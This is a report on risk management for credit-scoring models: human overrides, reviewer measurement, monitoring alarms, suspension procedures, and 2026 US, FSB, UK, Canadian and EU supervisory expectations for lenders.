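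Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, studied the same shock from the borrower's side. They compared Italian banks that used AI in credit scoring (nine at the start of 2019 and 14 by the end of 2020) with about 100 others. In normal times, a bank can take advantage of a long-standing customer firm that would find it hard to leave, and AI scoring reduced this effect. In the pandemic, long-standing customers generally got more credit and lower interest rates, but AI scoring gave them no extra protection.

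Banks can therefore use both kinds of information together, though each bank's mix affects who gets credit in a crisis. The study did not measure defaults, so it cannot show whether the support for old customers saved good firms or added to the banks' bad debt.

### Letting people adjust the model's answer

Most lenders can combine a model with human judgment by letting staff override the model. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested this in *Machine + Man* with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay after delivery. The suppliers used a credit-scoring service that recommended a credit limit for each customer. The researchers randomly gave half the suppliers an on-screen slider to raise or lower that limit.

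Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider. The whole improvement came from customers that were private firms without social media accounts. The model had little information about these firms, but their suppliers may have known the owners. For private firms with social media accounts, the slider made no clear difference.

The slider made results worse for customers that many suppliers were competing for. Suppliers with the slider also had a much larger increase in orders, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. In a bank, the sales department might willingly accept that risk while someone else bore the losses.

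The experiment does not show the long-term effect, because a payment a few days late is very different from a write-off. *Technology is changing lending*, a discussion of the study, also notes that suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommended limit. The experiment therefore shows the effect of making overrides easier rather than the effect of allowing them.

Evidence from an online lender in China is less encouraging. An AI model recommends whether to approve each small-business loan and on what terms. A loan officer then interviews the applicant for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the profit on loans approved in 2024 with the estimated profit under the AI's terms. The officers' changes lowered profit by about 0.5% of the loan on average, although they raised it in 52% of cases.

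The value officers added varied widely around the average. Officers added more when their notes contained facts from outside the data, such as an explanation for a lawsuit or a relative's promise of support. They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the end of the day on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. They also did worse at busy times and in the half hour before dinner.

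In July 2024, the lender began to judge officers explicitly on the default rate of their loans. After that, information from outside the data added more value and most of the conflicts of interest did less harm. But fatigue and complicated cases did more harm, perhaps because the officers had more to think about.

These figures probably understate what the officers contributed. The study covers only approved loans, so it leaves out bad loans that the AI recommended and an officer refused. The company had also brought people back because its AI was refusing too many applicants, and the AI would have refused 61% of the approved loans.

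Some overrides follow such regular patterns that a lender could build them into its model. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, studied 37,449 ratings of business customers at a large American bank. Managers often changed the scorecard's rating, usually to a riskier one, but an algorithm could reproduce their final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. The bank rated some customers more than 50 times, which may have made the managers easier to predict. The researchers did not test whether the managers' changes were right, because fewer than 1% of the loans defaulted.

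### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without properly weighing the evidence against it. Rubber-stamping means approving a decision without really examining it, perhaps because the reviewer lacks time or the authority to reject it. In both cases, a person nominally reviews the model's decisions, but its errors still end up in the lender's loan book.

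*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested how well professionals resist bad advice. Its participants were 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. The bankers saw 12 pairs of people and chose which person in each pair to lend to. Each "borrower" had earlier received money that tripled in value and had decided how much to return. The bankers earned more if they picked someone who had returned a lot.

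Some participants received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The second group followed the advice just as readily as the first, even though the researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Gaudeul and colleagues report in an abstract of the study that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases. They were hardly approving its choices routinely, since choosing between two people at random would produce agreement about half the time. More worryingly, participants did not distinguish between good and bad advice. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, so human discretion could also undo part of a model's advantage. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

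The experiment measured discrimination, not credit losses. Still, people who did not resist a bias the researchers had described to them seem unlikely to notice a PD that is too low when nobody has warned them. The result also counts against another of Hughes's claims, that an expert with a good model will always decide at least as well as an expert without one.

Reviewers stop looking for errors partly because errors are rare and take a long time to find. If a model is right about 98 of every 100 applicants and a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each, even a perfect reviewer works 25 hours for each error found. A reviewer who catches one of the two errors but wrongly overrides three correct decisions leaves the lender with 96 correct decisions, compared with 98 from the model alone.

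A few well-chosen overrides are therefore better than frequent ones. Tian Lu, who ran a field experiment with loan evaluators, reports the same pattern in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The evaluators improved on an already accurate algorithm by correcting a small number of its mistakes, while frequent disagreement made decisions worse. When they could see the main reasons behind a recommendation, they got better at choosing when to disagree, but did not disagree much more often. They were especially good at spotting recommendations whose reasons contradicted each other. The main gain was fewer wrongful refusals, without a significant increase in risky approvals.

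Explanations do not help a reviewer who cannot act on them. TechDispatch (2025), a data-protection report on human oversight, describes it as a common mistake to assume that operators have the authority to decide and a suitable way to override the system. American bank examiners also look for nominal approval, as the next section explains.

### How to measure a reviewer

A lender should first work out how good a reviewer has to be to cover the cost of the review. dotData, a software vendor, estimates that underwriting a car loan costs $40 to $70 per application and that most underwriters can handle 80 to 120 applications a month. At $55 each, the midpoint of that range, reviewing all 10,000 of the illustrative lender's loans would cost $550,000, about 60% of its expected profit of $0.9 million.

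Suppose the lender instead reviews only 1,000 borderline applicants with an average PD of 6%, and the reviewer refuses 200 of them.

| Default rate the refused applicants would have had | Losses avoided | Margin given up | Cost of review | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (no better than chance) | $48,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 | −$57,000 |
| 13% | $104,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 | −$1,000 |
| 18% | $144,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 | +$39,000 |

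The reviewer has to find people more than twice as risky as average to cover the cost of the reviews. The risk managers in the mortgage study found people about three times as risky, as in the last row. They were also reviewing loans of €139,000, where preventing a single default pays for hundreds of reviews. Even a good reviewer adds little on loans of $5,000.

When reviewers approve borrowers the model would have rejected, the lender can measure the results directly because it sees whether those borrowers repay. Suppose reviewers approve 200 such borrowers with an average probability of default of 8%. If the reviewers have no useful information beyond what the model uses, about 16 will default, give or take 4, and the lender will lose an average of $70 per loan. If only 8 default, the reviewers have probably found good borrowers, and each loan earns an average of $90 before the cost of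 review.

This test is unfair if the PDs are wrong for all borrowers, so the lender should also look at automatically approved loans just inside the cut-off. If those default 1.6 times as often as predicted, the benchmark for the reviewers' loans rises from 8% to about 13%.

A lender can judge its reviewers' refusals by randomly leaving some borderline cases to the model, as the American car lender did, and comparing default rates in the two groups. With 1,000 applicants in each group, it might see 60 defaults (6%) among the 1,000 unreviewed loans and 24 (3%) among the 800 that reviewers approved. A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance. But if review only cut the default rate from 6% to 5.4%, the lender would need about 13,000 applicants in each group to be reasonably sure that the difference was not due to chance. It therefore cannot use this method to measure small differences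 between individual reviewers.

The lender should compare profit per application as well as default rates, because a reviewer who refuses nearly everyone will have a very low default rate but earn the lender almost nothing.

Time per case gives an earlier warning. An underwriter who handles 100 applications in a 160-hour month has about an hour and a half for each. If the lender's records show an average of two minutes, the underwriter is not reading the bank statements. A long review is not necessarily a careful one, so the lender can also mix test files in with the real ones, such as an application whose payslip contradicts the stated income. If a reviewer catches only five of 20 such files, the lender knows within weeks that the review is not working. Sorting the results by time of day and workload would show whether tiredness is part of the problem, as it was at the Chinese lender.

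### Failures that case review misses

A reviewer who judges one applicant at a time will hardly notice a slow shift across the whole loan book. In a recession, most of the extra defaulters will be ordinary people who lose their jobs after they borrow, and a reviewer can't see that in advance from the documents in the file.

Reviewers also see only the cases the system sends them. At the European mortgage bank, 89% of applications never reached a risk manager. Suppose the illustrative lender reviews its riskiest 1,000 loans while the model understates every PD by 37%. With an average stated PD of 6%, about 95 of these borrowers would default. Risk managers as good as those in the mortgage study would refuse 200 applicants, and about 38 of the remaining 800 would default. The reviews would therefore prevent 57 defaults, about a quarter of the 235 extra defaults in the whole book. The lender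 would still not know that its model was wrong.

A fault in the data can mislead both the reviewer and the model, as probably happened in the Commonwealth Bank's sample checks. A reviewer who sees only applications near the cut-off will also miss those that the fault has moved well into the approval range.

Reviewers can still help find such problems if the lender collects what they notice. They should record a reason for each override, chosen from a short list, with space for a comment. Suppose reviewers handle 300 cases a month and normally report 9 in which the income on the screen does not match the payslip. If they report 30 one month, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, which commonly moves the number by only 3. Each reviewer may have seen just a few of these cases and treated them as isolated mistakes, but someone who reads the monthly total can have the data feed checked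 the same day.

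## Who must report, who can stop a model, and what supervisors ask

A report of unusually many missed payments, or a monthly count of the faults reviewers notice, prevents losses only if someone is required to read it and can change what the lender does next. The lender can choose that person before a model makes its first decision. Supervisors in several countries describe similar arrangements, but the supervisors differ in which lenders they cover and what they can enforce.

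### A working arrangement inside the lender

The lender first needs an inventory of every model in use or under development. Each entry gives the model's version, the products and customers it is for, its data sources, the other systems that use its results, and the person who owns it. The inventory should also include simple calculators and fixed rules, since a calculator caused the Commonwealth Bank's wrongly approved overdrafts.

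The owner is responsible for the model's results. The head of consumer lending is a natural choice, because that person can change the cut-off the same day. But a manager whose bonus depends on the volume of lending has a reason to explain away bad figures, so the lender also needs an independent challenger. In guidance issued in April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the two other main US banking regulators say that challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. Internal audit, where it has a role, checks that the arrangement works and generally does not retest the models.

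Each month, the owner and the challenger receive the same report on the same day, so neither can hold it back. It needs only one page per model, showing the number of applications and approvals, the average PD, early arrears compared with the expected number, the overrides with their reasons, and every open alarm with the name of the person dealing with it. If the owner does not answer an alarm within ten working days, the challenger can act alone, so a manager cannot keep lending by not replying.

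The lender also agrees in advance what each kind of alarm leads to. The illustrative lender might use these rules:

| Action | When | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | One measure crosses its limit | Owner, within ten working days |
| Adjust estimates | Defaults are too high in every score band, but the ranking still works | Owner and challenger together |
| Tighten the cut-off | The expected saving is greater than the expected cost of a mistake | Owner or challenger alone |
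| Cap lending | The problem is in one new product or source of customers | Owner or challenger alone |
| Suspend and fall back | Wrong data are reaching the model, or its ranking is close to random | Owner, challenger or the manager on duty |

One person can tighten or stop lending, but the owner and the challenger must both agree to loosen it again. If the lender refuses too many people, it sees the effect in that month's sales figures, but the losses from approving too many may take a year or more to appear.

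### One alarm from start to finish

Suppose the economy weakens in January and raises every borrower's odds of default, as in the faulty loan book, but the lender does not know this yet. On 2 March, the monthly report shows that 26 of the 833 people who borrowed in January missed their first payment. The lender expected 17 and set its alarm at 24, so the owner has to investigate.

The payments team confirms that the lender's system collected instalments normally. An analyst compares 50 application forms with the figures the model used and finds no differences. The missed payments are spread across all customer sources in the usual proportions. The remaining explanations are chance or a general rise in risk.

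Before the report, the owner put the probability of such a rise at 2% because nothing in the business had changed. If risk has risen this much, 26 missed payments are about nine times as likely as if it hasn't, so the probability is now about 16%.

Whether that justifies tightening the cut-off depends on how much a wrong decision would cost. Suppose the customers fall into the four score bands used earlier, with PDs of 6%, 5%, 3% and 2%. Lowering the cut-off from 6.25% to 3.9% would mean refusing customers in the two riskiest bands, which make up half of all loans.

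| Expected monthly result | If risk has risen | If risk has not risen |
|---|---|---|
| Two riskier bands | −$37,000 | +$14,000 |
| Two safer bands | +$35,000 | +$61,000 |

Tightening the cut-off saves $37,000 a month if risk has risen and costs $14,000 a month if it has not. It is therefore worthwhile if the probability that risk has risen is above 14 ÷ (14 + 37), or about 27%. Because the probability is 16%, the owner leaves the cut-off alone and records why, and the challenger agrees.

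On 1 April, the next report shows that 27 of February's borrowers missed their first payment. The data from the two months together raise the probability to about 74%. The owner lowers the cut-off to 3.9% that day and, with the challenger's agreement, adds 0.49 to every applicant's log-odds. The finance department uses the same PDs to calculate provisions, so it sets aside more money.

By early August, the lender knows that 66 January borrowers fell at least 30 days behind within six months. It had expected 42, so the owner and the challenger keep the changes. If the number had been 43, they would have restored the old cut-off, after giving up about $57,000 of profit over four months.

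Even this quick response does not restore the lender's planned profit. The 2,500 loans the lender made between January and March will produce about $240,000 in unplanned losses. The safer borrowers have also become riskier, and the lender now earns $35,000 a month from them instead of $61,000. Monitoring lets the lender avoid new loans that lose money on average, but it cannot make the economy safer.

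### When to stop a model

Suspending all lending in April would have been a mistake, because half of the loans were still profitable. Suspension suits faults that leave the lender unable to tell good applicants from bad ones. Suppose a supplier starts sending yearly incomes instead of monthly ones, and 15% of the people the model then approves will default. The 27 loans made each day would then lose about $9,600. A one-day stop when nothing is wrong costs about $2,500 in expected profit, if the applicants go elsewhere. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of the fault is above roughly one in five. The manager on duty should be able to stop lending without waiting for a committee to meet.

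The lender also has to decide in advance what will replace the model. The previous version is a good fallback if the fault is in new code, but not if both versions use the same faulty data. Manual review requires enough underwriters. If the lender normally approves 60% of applicants, it receives about 1,400 applications a month and would need 14 underwriters, each handling 100. With only three, it would have to cap applications at about 300 a month, perhaps by serving existing customers first.

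Staff should practise switching off a model, or they may find out in an emergency that the procedure does not work. Sources told Reuters that supervisors are asking euro area banks to ensure they can switch off and restart systems in a controlled way (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Significant gaps remained at some firms. The supervisors were mainly worried about cyberattacks, but a lender needs the same ability when a credit model fails.

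### What monitoring costs, and when less is enough

The following costs are assumptions for the illustrative lender, not survey results.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Half of an analyst's time | $60,000 |
| A tenth of a senior challenger's time | $20,000 |
| Data and software | $20,000 |
| Investigating false alarms | $6,000 |
| Total | $106,000 |

This is about 12% of the lender's expected annual profit of $0.9 million. In the example, tightening the cut-off saved $37,000 a month. Noticing the problem after three months, because of monitoring, saves about $340,000 if the lender would otherwise have taken 12 months, and about $790,000 if it would have taken 24. Monitoring therefore pays for itself if a problem of this size occurs more than about once every three to seven years.

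This result is closer than the losses in earlier sections might suggest. The 13 years of mortgages in Kiefer and Mayock's study included only one housing crisis. But the same monthly report would also catch smaller, more frequent problems, such as data faults or a bad source of customers, which would add to the savings.

The lender's size has the largest effect on whether the full arrangement pays for itself. A lender with ten times as many loans saves about ten times as much from the same report, while the analyst's work hardly increases. A lender with 1,000 loans a year would save between $34,000 and $79,000 per problem, so the full arrangement would pay for itself only if such problems occurred more than once a year.

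The small lender would also learn less from its figures. It expects 20 missed first payments a year, or fewer than two a month, and would see about 32 a year in the faulty case. A monthly alarm would therefore be almost useless. It would do better to compare a few application forms with the model's inputs every month, check the average PD every quarter, count early arrears once a year, and limit the number of loans to unfamiliar customers. If this takes an analyst eight days a year at $500 a day, it costs $4,000, the same as one default.

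Light monitoring can also be enough at a large bank when little money depends on the model. A trial of 50 loans of $5,000 puts at most $250,000 at risk. Under the April guidance, a bank may simply identify an immaterial model, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material. The bank could require full monitoring once the trial passes 500 loans. Without such a limit, a successful trial could become the bank's main product while its monitoring stayed the same.

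### The American guidance of April 2026

The April guidance, known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011 that expected banks to review each model at least once a year. The new version has no fixed timetable, and banks set the frequency and depth of their checks according to each model's risk. The guidance still covers most of the arrangement above, including named responsibilities, independent challenge, comparison of predictions with outcomes, and procedures for responding to problems. Its remedies for a model that performs badly include adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it, but it does not give any particular person the power to stop a model.

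The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary scorecards and machine-learning models that predict default, but not AI agents or generative AI, which produces text and other content.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the definition of a model is narrower than in 2011. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A serviceability calculator like the Commonwealth Bank's could well fall outside it. But the regulators say that a bank's usual risk management should determine the controls on such tools.

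The guidance also states that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote says supervisors can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from insufficient management of model risk. An examiner who finds no monthly report therefore has to show that its absence endangers the bank.

**The case for flexibility.** In announcing the guidance, the OCC (2026) said it wanted to reduce unnecessary burden and fit supervision to each bank's size and complexity. The arithmetic supports part of this. A bank that spent $10,000 a year reviewing each of its 200 small models would spend $2 million a year, much of it on models whose failure would cost less than the review. Staff who spend their time documenting trivial models also have less time for the main lending model. A strict rule may also discourage a bank from replacing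 an old scorecard with a better one, because the change would require more paperwork.

The case against optional guidance is that it is least effective at the banks that most need outside pressure. A bank that bears its own losses already has a reason to monitor its main models. Rules are most useful where the people making the decisions do not bear the losses, for instance because they earn volume bonuses or sell the loans. Deposit insurance adds to the problem, as in the failure of NextBank.

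A second change makes early intervention harder. Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal finding of a problem that the bank has to correct. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted a rule in August 2026 directing examiners towards material financial risks. The agencies wanted examiners to focus less on process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

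Since 2 November, examiners have been able to issue an MRA only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets the rule's criteria for material financial risk. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) notes that a practice can meet these criteria before any loss occurs. For a credit model, though, the best evidence of material risk is often the monitoring report. If the bank has not produced one, the examiner may have to assemble that evidence from the loan records or wait for defaults.

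The rule gives the agencies some discretion to treat large banks more strictly. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* explains that the OCC may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices it would not pursue at a community bank.

This much flexibility seems right for minor models but too much for the models that approve most of a bank's loans. A minimum requirement for those, such as a quarterly comparison of expected and actual arrears, would cost a large bank very little. Guidance specific to credit scoring has instead shrunk, because the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

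The regulators may add to the rules. In April they said they planned to ask for public comments on model risk, including banks' use of AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had separately called for assessing whether existing guidance was "fit for the future". The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers meanwhile must work out many questions about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves.

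### The OCC's guide for examiners

The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a guide for its examiners. The title is the federal government's new term for AI in general and does not refer to machines more capable than people.

The guide sorts uses of AI into four illustrative levels of risk, based on the consequences of a mistake, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts, and several other factors. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the top level includes real-time credit decisions and payments that AI agents make on their own. Underwriting in which AI assists a person is one level lower. Summaries of internal documents for credit memos are in the third level if a person must review them.

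Examiners are to check whether human oversight is real. A reviewer needs the expertise, information, time and authority to reject, change or halt an action, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. The OCC warns against reducing the reviewer's role to "a nominal click" and notes that large numbers of approvals can leave too little time to intervene. Banks may have to support their claims of human oversight with records of approvals and interventions, and a log showing 300 approvals in an hour would be poor evidence of review.

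Under the guide, examiners may treat a system acting outside its approved purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. By that standard, a lender that used a model for customers from a new website without approval would have a problem on the first day, before anyone had missed a payment. The guide also covers kill switches, limits on how fast a system can act, and tested fallbacks.

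Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC describes the guide as "more applicable to generative and agentic SI" and leaves other models under the April guidance. A bank that approves $5,000 loans instantly with logistic regression can lose as much to bad debt as one that uses an AI agent, but the new examples of top-level risk mainly concern AI agents. The OCC itself says that risk depends more on consequences than on technical sophistication, which is a good argument for applying the same oversight tests to both.

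The guide creates no new requirements, so neither bank would break a rule by ignoring it. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it either. The guide is still likely to influence banks, because bankers will prepare for the questions that examiners may ask. Tolomia (2026) describes a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI, including its use in lending, in every regular examination, mainly to gather facts.

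### International, British and Canadian expectations

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published 12 sound practices for AI on 15 October 2026. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that, under these practices, boards and senior managers set and oversee the overall approach to AI, and firms assess the importance and risk of each use at the start and afterwards. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that firms should test AI and monitor it continuously, in proportion to its importance and risk.

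The FSB strengthened its advice on AI agents after consulting on a draft. It says firms should set clear triggers for when an agent has to ask for human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. For a lending agent, a trigger could be any loan above $20,000 or any applicant from a new source. Such triggers would not catch a PD that is slightly too low for everyone, so the lender would still need the monthly report. The FSB cannot fine banks or give them orders, so its practices have force only if national supervisors adopt them.

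Britain puts more emphasis on individual responsibility. The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to calculate capital requirements from their own models. Each of these banks must make a senior manager accountable for its whole model risk framework, and must have procedures for restricting a model's use and escalating poor performance. The statement's five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, model development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit model risk.

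SS1/23 handles calculators better than the American guidance does. Banks should consider applying the relevant controls to complex rules and algorithms that materially affect decisions, even if these do not count as models. The statement sets expectations rather than detailed legal requirements, but the Bank of England can use its general powers against a bank whose risk management is inadequate, and can hold the responsible senior manager to account.

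Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions. It covers models, including AI and machine learning, from design through monitoring to retirement. Small institutions can use simpler controls, but there is no size threshold like the American $30 billion. This seems a better way to deal with small lenders, provided that supervisors accept simpler monitoring. The guideline does not cover provincially regulated credit unions or most non-bank lenders.

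### European rules on credit scoring

European officials put more emphasis on checks by people. In May 2026, Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority (EBA), said in an interview that when banks use AI for credit assessments, people should check the results at several points in the process as well as at the end (The Business Times, *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*). Her remarks are not a rule.

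Checks at several points can stop data faults before they affect the PD, but they offer little protection against a rise in every borrower's risk. The EBA's request would do more to prevent bad debt if one of those checks covered total arrears across the loan book.

EU data protection law already limits fully automated credit decisions. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender gives it a decisive role. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* explains that firms relying on such scores need safeguards, including genuine human intervention. These safeguards protect people whom a model wrongly refuses, but they will rarely expose a model that approves too many borrowers, since approved customers seldom complain.

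The EU's AI Act goes further and classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The company supplying the system will need risk management, data controls, technical documentation, event logs and provision for human oversight, according to Dziennik.pl's *Bank oceni klienta dzięki AI. Algorytm sprawdzi Twoje dochody i historię płatności*. The bank using it will have to assign capable people to oversee it, check the input data under the bank's control, monitor the system and respond to risks. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

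Under the Act, the people overseeing the system must also be able to stop it. The bank must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These are the strongest duties in the rules compared here, but their purpose is to protect applicants. A model that understates defaults by 37% could ruin a lender without triggering the duty to suspend, although the Act's requirements for accuracy and good data would make the fault less likely. Banks can meet the Act's monitoring duty by following existing EU rules on internal governance, so the quality of their monitoring will still depend largely on banking supervisors. The Act also does not cover the scoring of companies and may not cover logistic regression.

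### Models bought from outside

A lender that buys its model from a supplier still bears the losses. American regulators expect a bank to understand a purchased model's design, data and performance, and to compare its predictions with outcomes, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. The bank can do most of this with its own records, for which it needs the supplier's estimated probability of default for each applicant, the model version and the borrower's later payments.

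The lender also needs rights in the contract. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists points from the OCC guide, including advance notice of material changes, responsibility for errors, and the right to monitor, test, restrict or end the use of a system. A right to 30 days' notice would have helped little with Equifax's wrong scores, because the error was unintended. The lender should also run the same test applicants through the supplier's system every day.

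A bank might buy a scoring service built on another company's AI and have no contract with that company. Under the OCC guide, the bank generally remains accountable for the risks. In the EU, as Dziennik.pl points out, a bank with a supplier's certificate must still check that the cut-off and data suit its own customers.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who should monitor | Who may stop a model | What a supervisor can enforce |
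|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, April 2026 | Banks, mainly those above $30bn in assets | The bank decides; challengers need the standing to bring about changes | Nothing for non-compliance alone; action over unsafe practices and violations of law |
| OCC guide, November 2026 | Banks under OCC supervision, mainly for generative and agentic AI | Reviewers with authority to reject or halt | No new duties; existing law and rules on unsafe practices |
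| FSB practices, October 2026 | Financial firms, according to risk | The firm decides, under its board's oversight | Nothing directly |
| UK SS1/23, since May 2024 | Banks with approved internal capital models | The bank decides, under an accountable senior manager | Expectations, backed by general powers over banks and senior managers |
| Canada's E-23, from May 2027 | All federally regulated institutions | The institution decides | Expectations, backed by general supervisory powers |
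| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Suppliers and users of AI that scores people | The people assigned to oversee it; the user must suspend it in some cases | Legal duties, with fines |

Only the EU's rules require a lender to suspend a model in defined circumstances, and those circumstances do not include bad debt. Everywhere else, the lender itself has to create the power to stop a model.

### Small banks, credit unions and non-bank lenders

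The illustrative lender has about $100 million in outstanding loans, far below the American threshold. The April guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that depends heavily on complex models, but the bank largely decides for itself whether it is. The OCC also does not require community banks to validate their models every year. That policy is sensible for a bank with a few simple scorecards but risky for one that grows quickly by lending through a single new model.

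A size threshold can also miss a model that many small lenders share. Suppose 100 banks, each with $1 billion in assets, buy the same scoring service. Together they have $100 billion in assets, but none is above the threshold. An error in the service would affect all of them, but each bank would see only a few extra defaults. The supplier, or a supervisor with data from all 100 banks, could find the error much sooner than any one bank could.

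Credit unions have a wider gap in oversight. In a May 2025 report on AI in financial services, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that their federal regulator's guidance on models was limited in scope and detail, and that the regulator had no authority to examine outside technology suppliers. A small credit union that buys its scoring model therefore has to question the supplier with little help from the regulator.

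Federal guidance on model risk does not cover non-bank lenders, although consumer protection and fair-lending laws do. One of those laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, comes close to requiring monitoring. Under its Regulation B, a scoring system counts as statistically sound only if the lender periodically revalidates it and adjusts it as necessary to keep its predictive ability. But a lender needs that status mainly to use an applicant's age in the score, and the regulation sets no interval for revalidation.

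State regulators may close some of the gap. They license many non-bank lenders and supervise state-chartered banks, and their national association issued an AI framework for examiners in September 2026. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) describes it as risk-based and, like the federal guides, reliant mostly on existing principles. Until a supervisor asks for more, the best external check on a non-bank lender may be the investors and banks that fund its loans. They can demand monthly arrears figures by loan vintage and stop buying when the figures worsen.
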